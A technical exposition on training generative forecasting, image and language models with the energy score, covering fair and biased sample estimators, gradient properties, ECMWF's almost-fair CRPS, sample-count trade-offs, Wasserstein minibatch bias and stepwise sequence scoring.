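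The results on real weather data are more mixed. In one task, the operator of a North Sea wind farm must commit to a level of power six hours ahead. Turbines shut down when the wind exceeds roughly 22 metres per second, which happens in about 5% of observations, and failing to deliver promised power is expensive. At these speeds, setting $w = 0.9$ improved the energy score by 12% and the cost by 11% for a diffusion model whose denoising network is itself a generator that takes noise as input. The gap between predicted and actual cost shrank by 22%. Forecasts became slightly worse at wind speeds where output is flat, because the cost there doesn't depend on the exact speed and the energy score has a weight of only $1-w$. The average cost over all conditions barely changed. For a one-step implicit generator, the energy score got worse as $w$ rose. This model was already well calibrated at high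 wind speeds, so the second term had little to correct.

A second task concerned frost protection in Berlin, where frost occurs in about a quarter of the observations. The average cost again stayed nearly flat as $w$ rose, while the energy score got worse. The gap between predicted and actual cost shrank by about 15% in the best setting. The decision term therefore seems most useful for rare events that a model trained on the energy score fits badly, and much less useful for common ones.

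The lemma covers expected scores, and training uses estimates. The energy part can be unbiased (with the fair estimator), but an action chosen from $M$ samples is slightly worse on average than one chosen from the full distribution. Raeth and Ludwig bound the effect. If the bias in expected cost is at most $B/M$ for some constant $B$, the forecast that minimises the sample-based loss lies within an energy distance of

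$$\frac{4w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{B}{M}$$

of the true distribution. The bound is zero when $w = 0$ and grows without limit as $w$ approaches 1. They trained with 10 samples, and the benefit on the synthetic task held for every number they tried from 5 to 50. The weight is harder to set. In the frost task, some forecasts lost their spread around the freezing point once $w$ exceeded 0.5, although the combined score is strictly proper for every $w$ below 1.

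## Estimating the loss from a few samples

The energy loss contains two averages over everything the generator could produce. With exponent $\alpha = 1$, the loss for an observed outcome $y$ is

$$L(p,y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

and nobody can compute either average exactly for a deep network. Training replaces them with averages over a handful of samples. The details of the replacement matter more than one might expect, because a small slip in counting the pairs changes which model is best.

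### Building the estimator

Take one training pair, a context $c$ and its observed outcome $y$. Draw $N$ independent noise vectors $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and run the generator on each of them with the same context, which gives samples $x_n = G_\theta(z_n,c)$. For the fit term, average the distances from the samples to $y$. For the spread term, average the distances over all pairs of *different* samples. There are $N(N-1)$ such pairs if we count each in both orders, so

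$$\hat L_N = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|x_n-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n\neq k}|x_n-x_k| .$$

Suppose the target is 2 and we compute the fair estimator from the samples 1, 3 and 6. The distances to the target are 1, 1 and 4, which average to 2, and doubling this gives a fit term of 4. The distances between samples are 2, 5 and 3, which average to 3.33. Subtracting this from the fit term gives a loss of 0.67.

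The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over draws of the noise is exactly $L(p,y)$. Every $x_n$ has distribution $p$, so each term in the first sum has expectation $\mathbb{E}|X-y|$. If $n \neq k$, then $x_n$ and $x_k$ are two independent draws from $p$, so each term in the second sum has expectation $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$. Dividing by the number of terms gives the two averages in $L(p,y)$. $\square$

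Both sums can use the same samples, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent. The proof needs at least two samples. It also works for any other exponent, as long as the averages are finite.

The proof and the method both depend on the samples being independent of each other. A generator that could coordinate its samples might always return the pair $-4$ and $4$. If the data come from a standard normal distribution, the target almost always lies between the two samples, in which case the fit term and the spread term are both 8 and the loss is zero. The true distribution has a higher expected loss of $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 1.13, so training would favour the coordinated generator. Using a separate noise vector for each sample prevents this, provided that no layer of the network mixes the samples. Batch normalisation, which rescales each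 activation using statistics of the whole batch, would break this condition if the batch contained several samples for the same context.

Rearranging the sums gives a second way to read the estimator:

$$\hat L_N = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n\neq k}\big(|x_n-y|+|x_k-y|-|x_n-x_k|\big).$$

The loss for $N$ samples is therefore the average, over all pairs, of a loss for two samples. By the triangle inequality no pair can make a negative contribution. (This holds for $\alpha \le 1$. For larger exponents a pair that straddles the target can have a negative loss.)

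### Why one target per context is enough

The estimator copes with a single outcome per context because $y$ appears only in the fit term, and each distance there involves one outcome. Averaging over outcomes $Y$ from the data distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat L_N = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| = D_1(p,q) + \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'| ,$$

where $D_1$ is the energy distance. Only the last term would take two outcomes for the same context to estimate, and training can ignore it because it doesn't involve the generator.

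The term $\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$ is a problem only when the distance is trainable. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to complete a face from its left half. They measured distances between the outputs of a second network $h$, trained at the same time to maximize the energy distance. The term then becomes $\mathbb{E}|h(Y)-h(Y')|$, which depends on $h$. Estimating it takes two right halves for the same left half, and the data has only one. They used a fixed point, the origin, in place of the missing second outcome. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, the result is no longer a proper divergence, since two different distributions can reach its minimum.

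### Passing the gradient through the samples

We can differentiate a sample with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ by holding the noise $z_n$ fixed. The sample $x_n = G_\theta(z_n,c)$ is then a deterministic function of $\theta$, and the chain rule applies. This is the reparametrisation trick, which variational autoencoders also use.

Write $u(v) = v/|v|$ for the vector of length 1 in the direction of $v$. The derivative of the loss with respect to one sample is

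$$\frac{\partial \hat L_N}{\partial x_n} = \frac{2}{N}\Big[\,u(x_n-y) \;-\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq n} u(x_n-x_k)\Big].$$

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so the first term pulls the sample towards the target with a force of fixed size. The second term pushes it away from the other samples, and because it is an average of unit vectors, the push is never stronger than the pull. Backpropagation multiplies each of these vectors by the derivative of $G_\theta(z_n,c)$ with respect to $\theta$ and sums over the samples. The samples can't move independently, since one set of parameters produces all of them.

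We now have the gradient of an unbiased estimate. What training needs is an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and the two agree only if

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[g(\theta,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,z)\big],$$

where $g$ is the loss as a function of the parameters and the noise. This can fail. Let $z$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the generator output 1 if $z < \theta$ and 0 otherwise. If the target is 0, the expected distance to it is $\theta$, with derivative 1. For any fixed $z$, however, a tiny change in $\theta$ almost never changes the output, so the derivative inside the expectation is 0. Averaging more samples doesn't help, because they all have derivative 0. For the same reason, the energy loss can't directly train a generator that ends by choosing a word from a list.

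Swapping the gradient and the average is valid if $g$ is differentiable at $\theta$ for almost every $z$, and if its rate of change near $\theta$ stays below some bound $B(z)$ with a finite average. The distance function satisfies its part of the second condition because moving a point changes its distance to any other point by at most the distance moved. Kinks are harmless when the noise hits them with probability zero. For example, $|z+\theta|$ has a kink at $z = -\theta$, but for Gaussian $z$ the average of its slopes is exactly the slope of its average. Neural networks can add more kinks, because the activation function $\max(0,a)$ has one at $a = 0$. Pacchiardi and colleagues rely on a 2018 theorem of Bińkowski and colleagues, which guarantees the swap for such networks at almost every parameter value, under mild conditions on the architecture.

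### The two-sample loss in numbers

With $N = 2$ the estimator is

$$\hat L_2 = |x_1-y| + |x_2-y| - |x_1-x_2| .$$

Shao and colleagues train their image model EAR with this loss. Bellemare and colleagues use the same expression for their generator, but replace each image with the output of $h$.

When the outputs are single numbers, $\hat L_2$ is twice the distance from $y$ to the interval between the two samples. If $y$ lies inside the interval, its distances to the two samples add up to $|x_1-x_2|$, so the loss is 0. If $y$ lies outside, at a distance $d$ from the nearer sample, its distance to the farther one is $d + |x_1-x_2|$, and subtracting $|x_1-x_2|$ from the sum of the two distances leaves $2d$. The table uses a target of 2.

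| Samples | Sum of distances to the target | Distance between the samples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −50 and 60 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

In the second row, the derivative is 2 for the sample at 3 and 0 for the sample at 4, so the nearer sample moves towards the target and the farther one does not move.

In the last row, the loss is zero even though the samples are very far apart. The generator still can't lower its average loss by spreading its samples without limit, because it can't control which side of the target each one falls on. Suppose the outcome is always 2 and the model is a normal distribution centred at 2 with standard deviation $\sigma$. Half of all pairs fall on the same side of the target, and their loss is twice the distance from the target to the nearer sample. The average loss over all pairs is about $0.47\sigma$,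 so it grows in proportion to the spread. You can therefore learn very little about the model from the loss on a single pair, since only the average over many draws is strictly proper.

In more than one dimension, $\hat L_2$ is zero only if the target lies on the segment between the samples. The targets with any given loss form an ellipse (or its higher-dimensional version) with the two samples as its foci. For samples at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and a target at $(0,1)$, the loss is $2\sqrt2 - 2$, about 0.83.

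### What the plug-in estimator gets wrong

It is tempting to compute the spread term as the mean of the full $N \times N$ table of distances, which is one line of code. This table includes the distance from each sample to itself, which is always zero. The result is the plug-in estimator:

$$\hat L_N^{\text{plug}} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{n}|x_n-y| - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n,k}|x_n-x_k| .$$

This formula gives the exact energy loss of the distribution that puts probability $1/N$ on each of the $N$ points, so it is the right one when those points are the whole forecast. For a generator, though, the points are only a sample from the distribution we want to train.

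Only $N(N-1)$ of the $N^2$ entries have a nonzero expectation, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat L_N^{\text{plug}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-y| - c\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|, \qquad c = 1-\frac1N .$$

The expected value of this estimate is the true loss plus $\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, which penalizes diversity in the generator's samples. Because this extra term depends on the generator, it shifts the optimum, and training for longer or on more data doesn't remove the shift.

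To see how far the optimum moves, let the data come from $N(0,1)$ and the model be $N(0,\sigma^2)$. The difference between a model sample and an outcome is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, and the difference between two model samples is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. A centred normal variable has an average size of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Up to that common factor, the expected plug-in loss is

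$$2\sqrt{1+\sigma^2} - c\sqrt2\,\sigma .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2\sigma/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2} = \sqrt2\,c$. Squaring and solving for $\sigma^2$ gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{c^2}{2-c^2}.$$

With $c = 1$ the optimum is $\sigma = 1$, the truth. With the plug-in estimator it falls short:

| Samples $N$ | Factor $c$ on the spread term | Best $\sigma$ (truth is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
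| 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With one sample the loss has no spread term, so the best model always outputs the median. For large $N$ the learned spread is too small by a fraction of about $2/N$, so getting within 1% of the right spread takes around 200 samples. The same figures hold for spherical Gaussians in any number of dimensions, because both averages in the loss are multiplied by the same constant. Training with two samples gives 38% of the right spread, which would make a generator dangerously overconfident in weather forecasting or robotics.

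Some designers of image models deliberately weaken the spread term to trade variety for quality. The plug-in estimator also weakens it, as a side effect, by an amount that depends on how many samples fit in memory. Raeth and Ludwig point out that with the fair estimator, the objective is strictly proper for every number of samples. Training with two samples therefore has the same optimum as training with fifty, and only the gradient noise differs.

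### The fair estimator's blind spot

The fair estimator can also fail to penalize a stray sample. Suppose that $N-1$ of the samples equal the target and the last one lies at a distance $d$. The fit term is $2d/N$. The spread term has $2(N-1)$ ordered pairs that involve the stray sample, each at distance $d$, so their sum divided by $N(N-1)$ is also $2d/N$. The loss is therefore zero for every $d$, and the stray sample's gradient is zero too, because the pull towards the target and the push away from the other samples cancel.

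A milder version of this often happens with single-number outputs. The largest of the $N$ samples gets no gradient when the target lies below it, because the pull toward the target and the average push away from the other samples both have size 1 and act in opposite directions. The smallest sample likewise gets no gradient when the target lies above it. In the example with samples 1, 3 and 6 and a target of 2, only the sample at 3 moves.

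This doesn't contradict strict propriety, which is about the average over independent draws. Suppose that the outcome is always $y$, and that the generator produces $y$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a point at distance $d$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected loss is

$$2\varepsilon d - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d = 2\varepsilon^2 d .$$

The penalty for stray samples is positive, so the correct model still has the lowest expected loss. But the penalty grows with the square of the fraction of samples that are stray, because a pair of samples adds to it only when both are. If 1% of the samples land 100 units from the target, the fit term alone is 2 but the full loss is 0.02. Taking more samples doesn't change this, because it is a property of the energy score itself.

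*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a weather model trained with a modified loss that removes the flat direction. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) developed the model to produce an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts of the same weather. The network turns the current state of the atmosphere and random noise into a state six hours later. Its loss compares a few such forecasts with the recorded state using the CRPS, which for a single number is half the energy loss. Lang and colleagues worried about the flat direction because large models usually train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which keep only about three significant digits and so make exact ties between samples and target more likely.

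Their remedy, the almost fair CRPS, mixes the two estimators, with weight $\lambda$ on the fair one and $1-\lambda$ on the plug-in one. (They call the weight $\alpha$, but it has nothing to do with the exponent.) The fair estimator multiplies the spread term by 1 and the plug-in estimator by $1 - 1/N$, so the mixture multiplies it by

$$1-\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}.$$

They set $\lambda = 0.95$. With four samples, this gives $\epsilon = 0.0125$, the same shrinkage as the plug-in estimator with 80 samples. With two samples, $\epsilon = 0.025$, the same as the plug-in estimator with 40. There is now a small net pull on a lone stray sample towards the target. In the example with 1% of samples 100 units away, the expected loss with two samples rises from 0.02 to about 0.07, because the added part is proportional to the error rate, not its square.

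This loss is biased, and the Gaussian formula lets us estimate by how much. With four samples, $c = 0.9875$ and the formula gives $\sigma = 0.975$; with two, $c = 0.975$ and it gives $\sigma = 0.952$. The best model in this example is thus 2% to 5% too narrow, compared with 37% and 62% for the plug-in estimator. This bias seems worth accepting to avoid a flat direction in the loss, although a designer who trains in higher precision may not need to.

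Lang and colleagues also changed the order of the arithmetic. Computed separately, the fit and spread terms can be two large numbers that nearly cancel, and subtracting them in low precision loses most of the digits. They add up the loss pair by pair instead, as

$$\frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\sum_{n\neq k}\big(|x_n-y|+|x_k-y|-(1-\epsilon)|x_n-x_k|\big),$$

in which every term is zero or positive. The formula costs nothing extra and works equally well for the ordinary energy loss.

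The almost fair loss has since gone into routine use. ECMWF's ensemble system AIFS-ENS is based on this model, according to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026). In training, all samples start from the same atmospheric state, so the network learns only the uncertainty that remains when that state is given. In operation, each forecast also starts from a slightly different state, to represent measurement errors.

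### How many samples to draw

If the fair estimator has the right optimum for every $N$, the reason to draw more than two samples is to reduce the noise in the gradient. This noise comes from both the choice of generator samples and the choice of training pairs, and increasing $N$ reduces only the part from the generator samples.

A small example shows the proportions. Let the data be $N(0,1)$ and let the generator output $x = m + z$ with standard normal noise, at the optimum $m = 0$. Shifting all the samples leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the gradient with respect to $m$ comes from the fit term alone and equals $\frac2N\sum_n \mathrm{sign}(x_n-y)$. For a given $y$, each sign has mean $1-2\Phi(y)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Over the data this mean is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so its variance is $\frac13$. Each sign has a total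 variance of 1, which leaves $\frac23$ for the randomness of the sample. The variance of the gradient is therefore

$$4\Big(\frac13 + \frac{2}{3N}\Big) = \frac43\Big(1+\frac2N\Big).$$

Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 8 reduces the variance from 2 times its lower limit to 1.25 times, but increasing it to 12 reduces the variance only to 1.17 times the limit.

Increasing the number of samples $N$ also gave diminishing returns in experiments with the language model CALM. Shao and colleagues kept the exponent at 1, used 100 target vectors for each prediction, and again judged the text by BrierLM, where higher is better.

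| Samples $N$ | Gradient variance in the small example, relative to its limit | BrierLM of CALM | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.37 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 4.53 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 4.70 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 4.72 | 1.13 |

The first six extra samples raise the score by about 8% and compute by 22%. The next four raise compute by 13% and the score by 0.02, which is probably within the noise, since doubling the number of target vectors from 100 to 200 lowered the score by 0.03.

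Extra samples are cheap in CALM because of where the noise enters. The Transformer, which accounts for most of the computation, runs once per prediction. Only the small generative head at the end runs $N$ times. A straight line through the four costs puts the shared part at about 26 times the cost of one sample. We can combine this with the variance formula. Suppose that the shared part costs $a$ and each sample costs 1. For a fixed budget, the number of training pairs that one can afford is proportional to $1/(a+N)$, so the noise of the final gradient is proportional to

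$$\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)(a+N),$$

which is smallest at $N = \sqrt{2a}$. For $a = 26$ this gives about 7, close to the 8 that Shao and colleagues chose. The agreement is partly luck, as the variance formula comes from a single parameter of a toy model, but the dependence on $a$ should be more general.

In AIFS-CRPS the noise enters throughout the main part of the network, so every sample needs a full run of the model. This makes $a$ close to 0, and the formula then favours using the minimum of two samples and putting the saved computation into more training pairs. Lang and colleagues trained a version with a grid of roughly 1 degree on four samples and one with a grid of roughly 0.25 degrees on two, to limit the computation. The finer model still took about 7 days on 128 GPUs, compared with about 4 days on 64 GPUs for the coarser one. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the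 number of samples, because they also differ in resolution and in how the loss weights the upper atmosphere.

Pacchiardi and colleagues used 10 samples per training pair in their forecasting experiments and found that performance did not degrade with as few as 3. This is consistent with the toy calculation, where the variance is only about 40% higher at 3 samples than at 10.

CALM also draws many *targets*, which is unusual. Its encoder doesn't assign one fixed vector to each chunk of text but a Gaussian distribution of vectors, so a single training example can supply any number of targets $y_1,\dots,y_M$. The fit term becomes an average over all combinations of samples and targets,

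$$\frac{2}{NM}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}|x_n-y_m| ,$$

and the spread term stays as it was. The expected loss doesn't change, because each $y_m$ on its own is a valid target. Only the noise goes down. With 8 samples, BrierLM was 4.50 for one target, 4.56 for 16 and 4.70 for 100, at relative costs of 0.92, 0.94 and 1.00. A target is a draw from a known Gaussian and needs no run of the network. By these figures it costs around a fortieth of what a sample costs.

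The extra targets remove only the noise that the encoder adds, because they all represent the same chunk of text, and the data contain just one next chunk for each context. In most applications the encoder adds no noise, so the single observed outcome is the only target available.

### Why Wasserstein distances from minibatches mislead

The Wasserstein distance, like the energy distance, depends on how far apart outcomes are and can be computed from two sets of samples. But Bellemare and colleagues show that its gradients are biased when the data come in minibatches, the small random subsets that each training step uses.

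The extreme case is a minibatch with one outcome and one generated sample. The Wasserstein distance between two single points is the distance between them, $|x-y|$. Its average is the fit term without the spread term, so minimising it makes the generator collapse to the median.

Larger batches have the same problem in a weaker form. Bellemare and colleagues work it out for outcomes of 0 and 1. Let the data be 1 with probability $\theta^*$ and the model be 1 with probability $\theta$, which we suppose is known exactly. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta-\theta^*|$. A batch of $m$ outcomes replaces $\theta^*$ with the observed fraction of ones, $\hat\theta$, so the training loss is $|\theta-\hat\theta|$. Its gradient is +1 if $\theta$ is above $\hat\theta$ and −1 if it is below. For $m = 1$, $\hat\theta$ is either 0 or 1, and the expected gradient is

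$$(1-\theta^*)\cdot 1 + \theta^*\cdot(-1) = 1-2\theta^* ,$$

which doesn't depend on $\theta$. If $\theta^* = 0.6$, the expected gradient is −0.2 everywhere, and gradient descent pushes $\theta$ up until it reaches 1.

In general the minimum lies at the median of $\hat\theta$, but we want its mean. With $\theta^* = 0.6$ and batches of 6, the median is $\frac23$. With $\theta^* = 0.9$ and batches of 5, more than half of the batches (59%) consist only of ones, so the median is 1 and the model that minimizes the loss never outputs 0. By the same calculation, with batches of 64 the model would never output any outcome with a probability below about 1.1%.

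The energy distance for the same two distributions is $2(\theta-\theta^*)^2$. On a batch it becomes $2(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$, with gradient $4(\theta-\hat\theta)$. Since $\hat\theta$ equals $\theta^*$ on average, the expected gradient is the true gradient, $4(\theta-\theta^*)$. Using a batch of $m$ samples raises the average loss by $2\theta^*(1-\theta^*)/m$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$. The expected batch gradient is the true gradient for any scoring rule, because a scoring rule's expected value is an average over single outcomes. This argument doesn't cover the Wasserstein distance, because no scoring rule produces it.

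A bigger batch reduces the bias for any fixed pair of distributions, and Bellemare and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the gradient converges to the true one as the batch grows. But for every batch size there are data and model distributions for which the expected gradient is wrong by at least $2e^{-2}$, or about 0.27, when the true gradient has size 1. The worst cases occur when the data are nearly deterministic, which is roughly true of images given a context.

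"The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients" describes an experiment in which networks predicted the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, as a probability distribution over years. Minimising the minibatch Wasserstein loss gave clearly worse predictions than the alternatives, even when measured by the Wasserstein loss itself. The Cramér distance, which is half the energy distance for single numbers, gave the lowest error, with a slightly worse log-likelihood than maximum likelihood training. The paper also compares face completion by a generator trained with the energy distance and by a Wasserstein GAN, an adversarial network that estimates the Wasserstein distance with a second network. Given the same left half of a face, the Wasserstein GAN produced almost identical completions, while the other generator produced different hairstyles and backgrounds. The paper suggests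 that biased gradients explain the lack of variety, but it only conjectures that the adversarial form of the loss is still biased. The song experiment is better evidence of the effect of biased gradients, since only the loss differed between the networks.

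## Scoring a sequence one step at a time

The plain energy loss scores one vector for each context. Text, images and recordings are often too long to generate at once, so an autoregressive model treats each as a sequence $x = (x_1,\dots,x_T)$. To train such a model with a scoring rule, one can score each next-element prediction separately and add up the scores.

### The stepwise loss

Write $x_{<t}$ for the prefix, the elements before position $t$. For one training sequence the stepwise loss is

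$$L(p,x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} S\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\,x_t\big).$$

At every step the model receives the true prefix from the training sequence, even if it would have generated something else. Using the log score at each step gives the cross-entropy loss of ordinary language models. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) proposed the general form to train language models with other scoring rules. The image model EAR uses this form with the two-sample energy loss at each step.

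To prove that the true distribution is the only optimum, average the loss over training sequences from $q$. The term for position $t$ involves only the prefix and $x_t$, so we can average over $x_t$ first, with the prefix fixed. This gives the expected score of the model's prediction under the true conditional distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(p,x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim q}\Big[S\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

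Subtracting the same expression for the true distribution leaves a sum of divergences,

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(p,x)-\mathbb{E}\,L(q,x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim q}\Big[d\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

and none of them is negative. If $S$ is strictly proper, the sum is zero only if the model's conditional distribution equals the true one at every step, for every prefix that the data can contain (apart from a set of probability zero). Multiplying the conditionals then gives

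$$p(x) = \prod_t p(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \prod_t q(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = q(x). \qquad\square$$

An unbiased estimate of each score has the same expectation, so the fair estimator can replace the exact energy score at every step.

The loss does not constrain the model's predictions after prefixes that never occur in the data. This does no harm at the optimum, because a model with the right conditionals never generates such a prefix. But a real model makes small errors, which can lead to prefixes that were not in its training data.

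### Why whole sequences are rarely scored directly

One could also score the whole sequence as a single outcome. This makes no difference for the log score, since $\log p(x)$ is the sum of the stepwise terms $\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, but it does for other rules.

What makes the log score special is that it is local, which means that it depends on the forecast only through the probability of the observed outcome. To see that no other strictly proper rule is local, suppose that $S(p,i) = s_i(p_i)$ for some smooth functions $s_i$ and at least three outcomes. The expected score $\sum_i q_i s_i(p_i)$ must be highest at $p = q$ among all lists of probabilities that add up to one. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, $q_i s_i'(q_i)$ must then have the same value for every outcome $i$. Now hold $q_1$ fixed. The value of $q_2$ can still be anything between 0 and $1-q_1$, with the third outcome absorbing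 the change, so $q_2 s_2'(q_2)$ can't depend on $q_2$. It is a constant $A$, which gives $s_2(p) = A\log p + B_2$, and the other outcomes have the same form with the same $A$. $\square$

(With two outcomes the argument fails, because one probability determines the other. This is why the quadratic score for rain can be written in terms of the stated probability of what happened.)

Every strictly proper rule except the log score depends on the probabilities of outcomes that didn't occur. A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about $10^{94}$ possible texts, and the Brier score, $2p(y) - \sum_x p(x)^2$, contains a sum over all of them. Applying the Brier score to each token's conditional distribution instead requires 20 sums of 50,000 terms each.

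Sampling doesn't rescue the Brier score of a whole text. If we draw two texts $x$ and $x'$ from the model, then

$$\mathbf{1}[x=y] + \mathbf{1}[x'=y] - \mathbf{1}[x=x']$$

is an unbiased estimate of it, where each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. But two long texts almost never coincide, so the estimate is almost always zero whether the model is good or bad. For the language model CALM, Shao and colleagues use a Brier estimate of this kind only to evaluate text, and only on runs of up to four tokens.

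Scoring whole outputs becomes practical when many different texts count as the same outcome. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) groups a language model's solutions to a problem by final answer and applies the Brier score to the distribution over answers. Rewarding each correct answer would instead amount to scoring the model by its probability of giving the right answer, which isn't a proper score, as the rain example showed.

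The energy score of a whole sequence of vectors is easier to estimate, because one can join the vectors into one long vector and measure distances between samples of it. However, each sample requires generating a complete sequence and passing gradients back through every step, and distances between long vectors are only weakly sensitive to how the elements depend on each other.

### When the model cannot represent the conditionals

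The proof assumes a strictly proper rule, prefixes that come from the data, and a model that can represent every true conditional distribution. Real networks never quite meet the last condition, so the best model under the stepwise loss can differ from the best model under the whole-sequence score.

Take sequences of two symbols, each 0 or 1. The first symbol is 1 with probability 0.6. The second is 1 with probability 0.9 after a 1 and with probability 0.2 after a 0. Suppose the model ignores the first symbol when it predicts the second, so that it has to state a single probability $r$ for $x_2 = 1$. Across all sequences, the second symbol is 1 with frequency

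$$0.6\times0.9 + 0.4\times0.2 = 0.62 .$$

A forecaster who can't tell the cases apart does best by stating the overall frequency, so $r = 0.62$ is optimal under both the stepwise log and Brier scores.

The joint Brier score compares the probabilities of the four possible sequences. With step one held at its true value of 0.6, the squared distance to the truth is

$$2\times0.6^2\,(r-0.9)^2 + 2\times0.4^2\,(r-0.2)^2,$$

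which is lowest at $r = 0.356/0.52$, or about 0.685. The joint score weights the error after each prefix by the square of the prefix's probability, while the stepwise score weights it by the probability itself. Rare prefixes therefore matter less to the joint score.

Minimizing the joint Brier score over the step-one probability as well moves that probability to 0.72, even though the model could represent 0.6 exactly. The table gives each solution's excess loss over the true distribution, so lower is better.

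| Model's $P(x_1=1)$ | Model's $P(x_2=1)$ | Stepwise log | Stepwise Brier | Joint Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.62 | **0.269** | **0.235** | 0.113 |
| 0.6 | 0.685 | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.109 |
| 0.72 | 0.733 | 0.332 | 0.290 | **0.093** |

The stepwise rules agree here only because the model has a single free probability at step two. If the model instead assigned probability $r$ after a 1 and $r/2$ after a 0, optimizing the stepwise Brier score would give $r \approx 0.83$, and optimizing the stepwise log score would give $r \approx 0.86$.

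The stepwise compromise seems more sensible for generation. Nearly every prefix of a long sequence is rare, and squaring the prefix probabilities would put almost all the weight on the few most common prefixes.

### Learning from one long series

In weather forecasting, the training data are often a single long record whose observations depend on each other, so we can't treat them as independent draws from $q$. Pacchiardi and colleagues extend the stepwise loss to this case and call the result the "prequential" (predictive-sequential) score. A generator uses the last $k$ observations to forecast the one $l$ steps ahead, and the loss is the sum of the scores over the record.

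Their first theorem establishes when the summed score is strictly proper. If the generator conditions on everything observed so far and forecasts one step ahead, no further assumptions are needed, as in the proof above. With a limited window or a longer lead, the score is strictly proper only among processes in which the value at time $t+l$ depends on the past solely through the $k$ observations up to time $t$. In particular, the values between $t$ and $t+l$ must carry no extra information about that value.

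An example shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose each value of a series is the sum of two consecutive numbers from a sequence of independent standard normal draws, scaled to have variance 1. Neighbouring values then have correlation 0.5, but values two steps apart are independent. Forecasts two steps ahead from a single observation can't distinguish this series from pure noise, because the right forecast is a standard normal distribution in both cases. The weather experiment by Pacchiardi and colleagues has the same limitation. It forecasts three days ahead from one day's map, which trains the three-day forecast but gives no information about how one day leads to the next.

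The other theorem concerns consistency, which means that as the observed record grows, the parameters with the lowest loss on it approach those with the lowest expected loss. The theorem requires the series to be stationary in the long run, so that its average behaviour settles down, and mixing, so that distant observations become nearly independent. Without mixing, consistency can fail. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 and stays the same for every toss. A model that predicts one constant probability will converge to 0.2 or 0.8 on any single record, but the constant with the lowest expected loss is 0.5.

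Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to verify for real data. The theorem also assumes that exactly one set of parameters is best, which is false for neural networks, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the outputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the forecast distributions to converge anyway, but leave the proof to future work. For a generator trained with the energy score on bounded data, the remaining conditions are mild.

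### Predicting in random order

A model can generate the elements of a sequence in any order. The product of the conditional probabilities gives the same joint distribution whether the model fills in an image from left to right or in a random order, so the stepwise proof holds for any order and for an average over many orders.

EAR represents each image as 256 vectors and predicts them in random order. In training, it hides a random 70% to 100% of the vectors. The Transformer processes the visible ones, the generative head predicts each hidden one, and the energy loss is applied to each prediction. Generation starts with every vector hidden and reveals them over 64 steps, a few at first and more towards the end. Ge and colleagues use the same masking ratios for recorded brain activity, with as few as 16 generation steps.

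EAR reveals four vectors per step on average, a case the proof doesn't cover. The loss scores each hidden vector separately, so it trains the distribution of each one given the visible vectors, but not how vectors revealed together depend on each other. Suppose two regions of an image are always the same colour, both black or both white with equal probability. A model that reveals both in one step, with separate noise for each, will give them different colours half the time. Revealing only a few vectors at the beginning probably limits this error, because by the later steps the visible vectors already settle most such choices.

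Shao and colleagues also tried causal order, in which each vector depends only on those before it in a fixed sequence. The results were far worse, with an FID of around 20 compared with 2.83 for the smallest random-order model. Causal order did badly with both continuous vectors and discrete codes, so the energy loss is not the cause. They suggest that causal models overfit, which is plausible because a fixed order gives the same 256 prefix-target pairs for an image in every epoch, while random masks give new ones each time.

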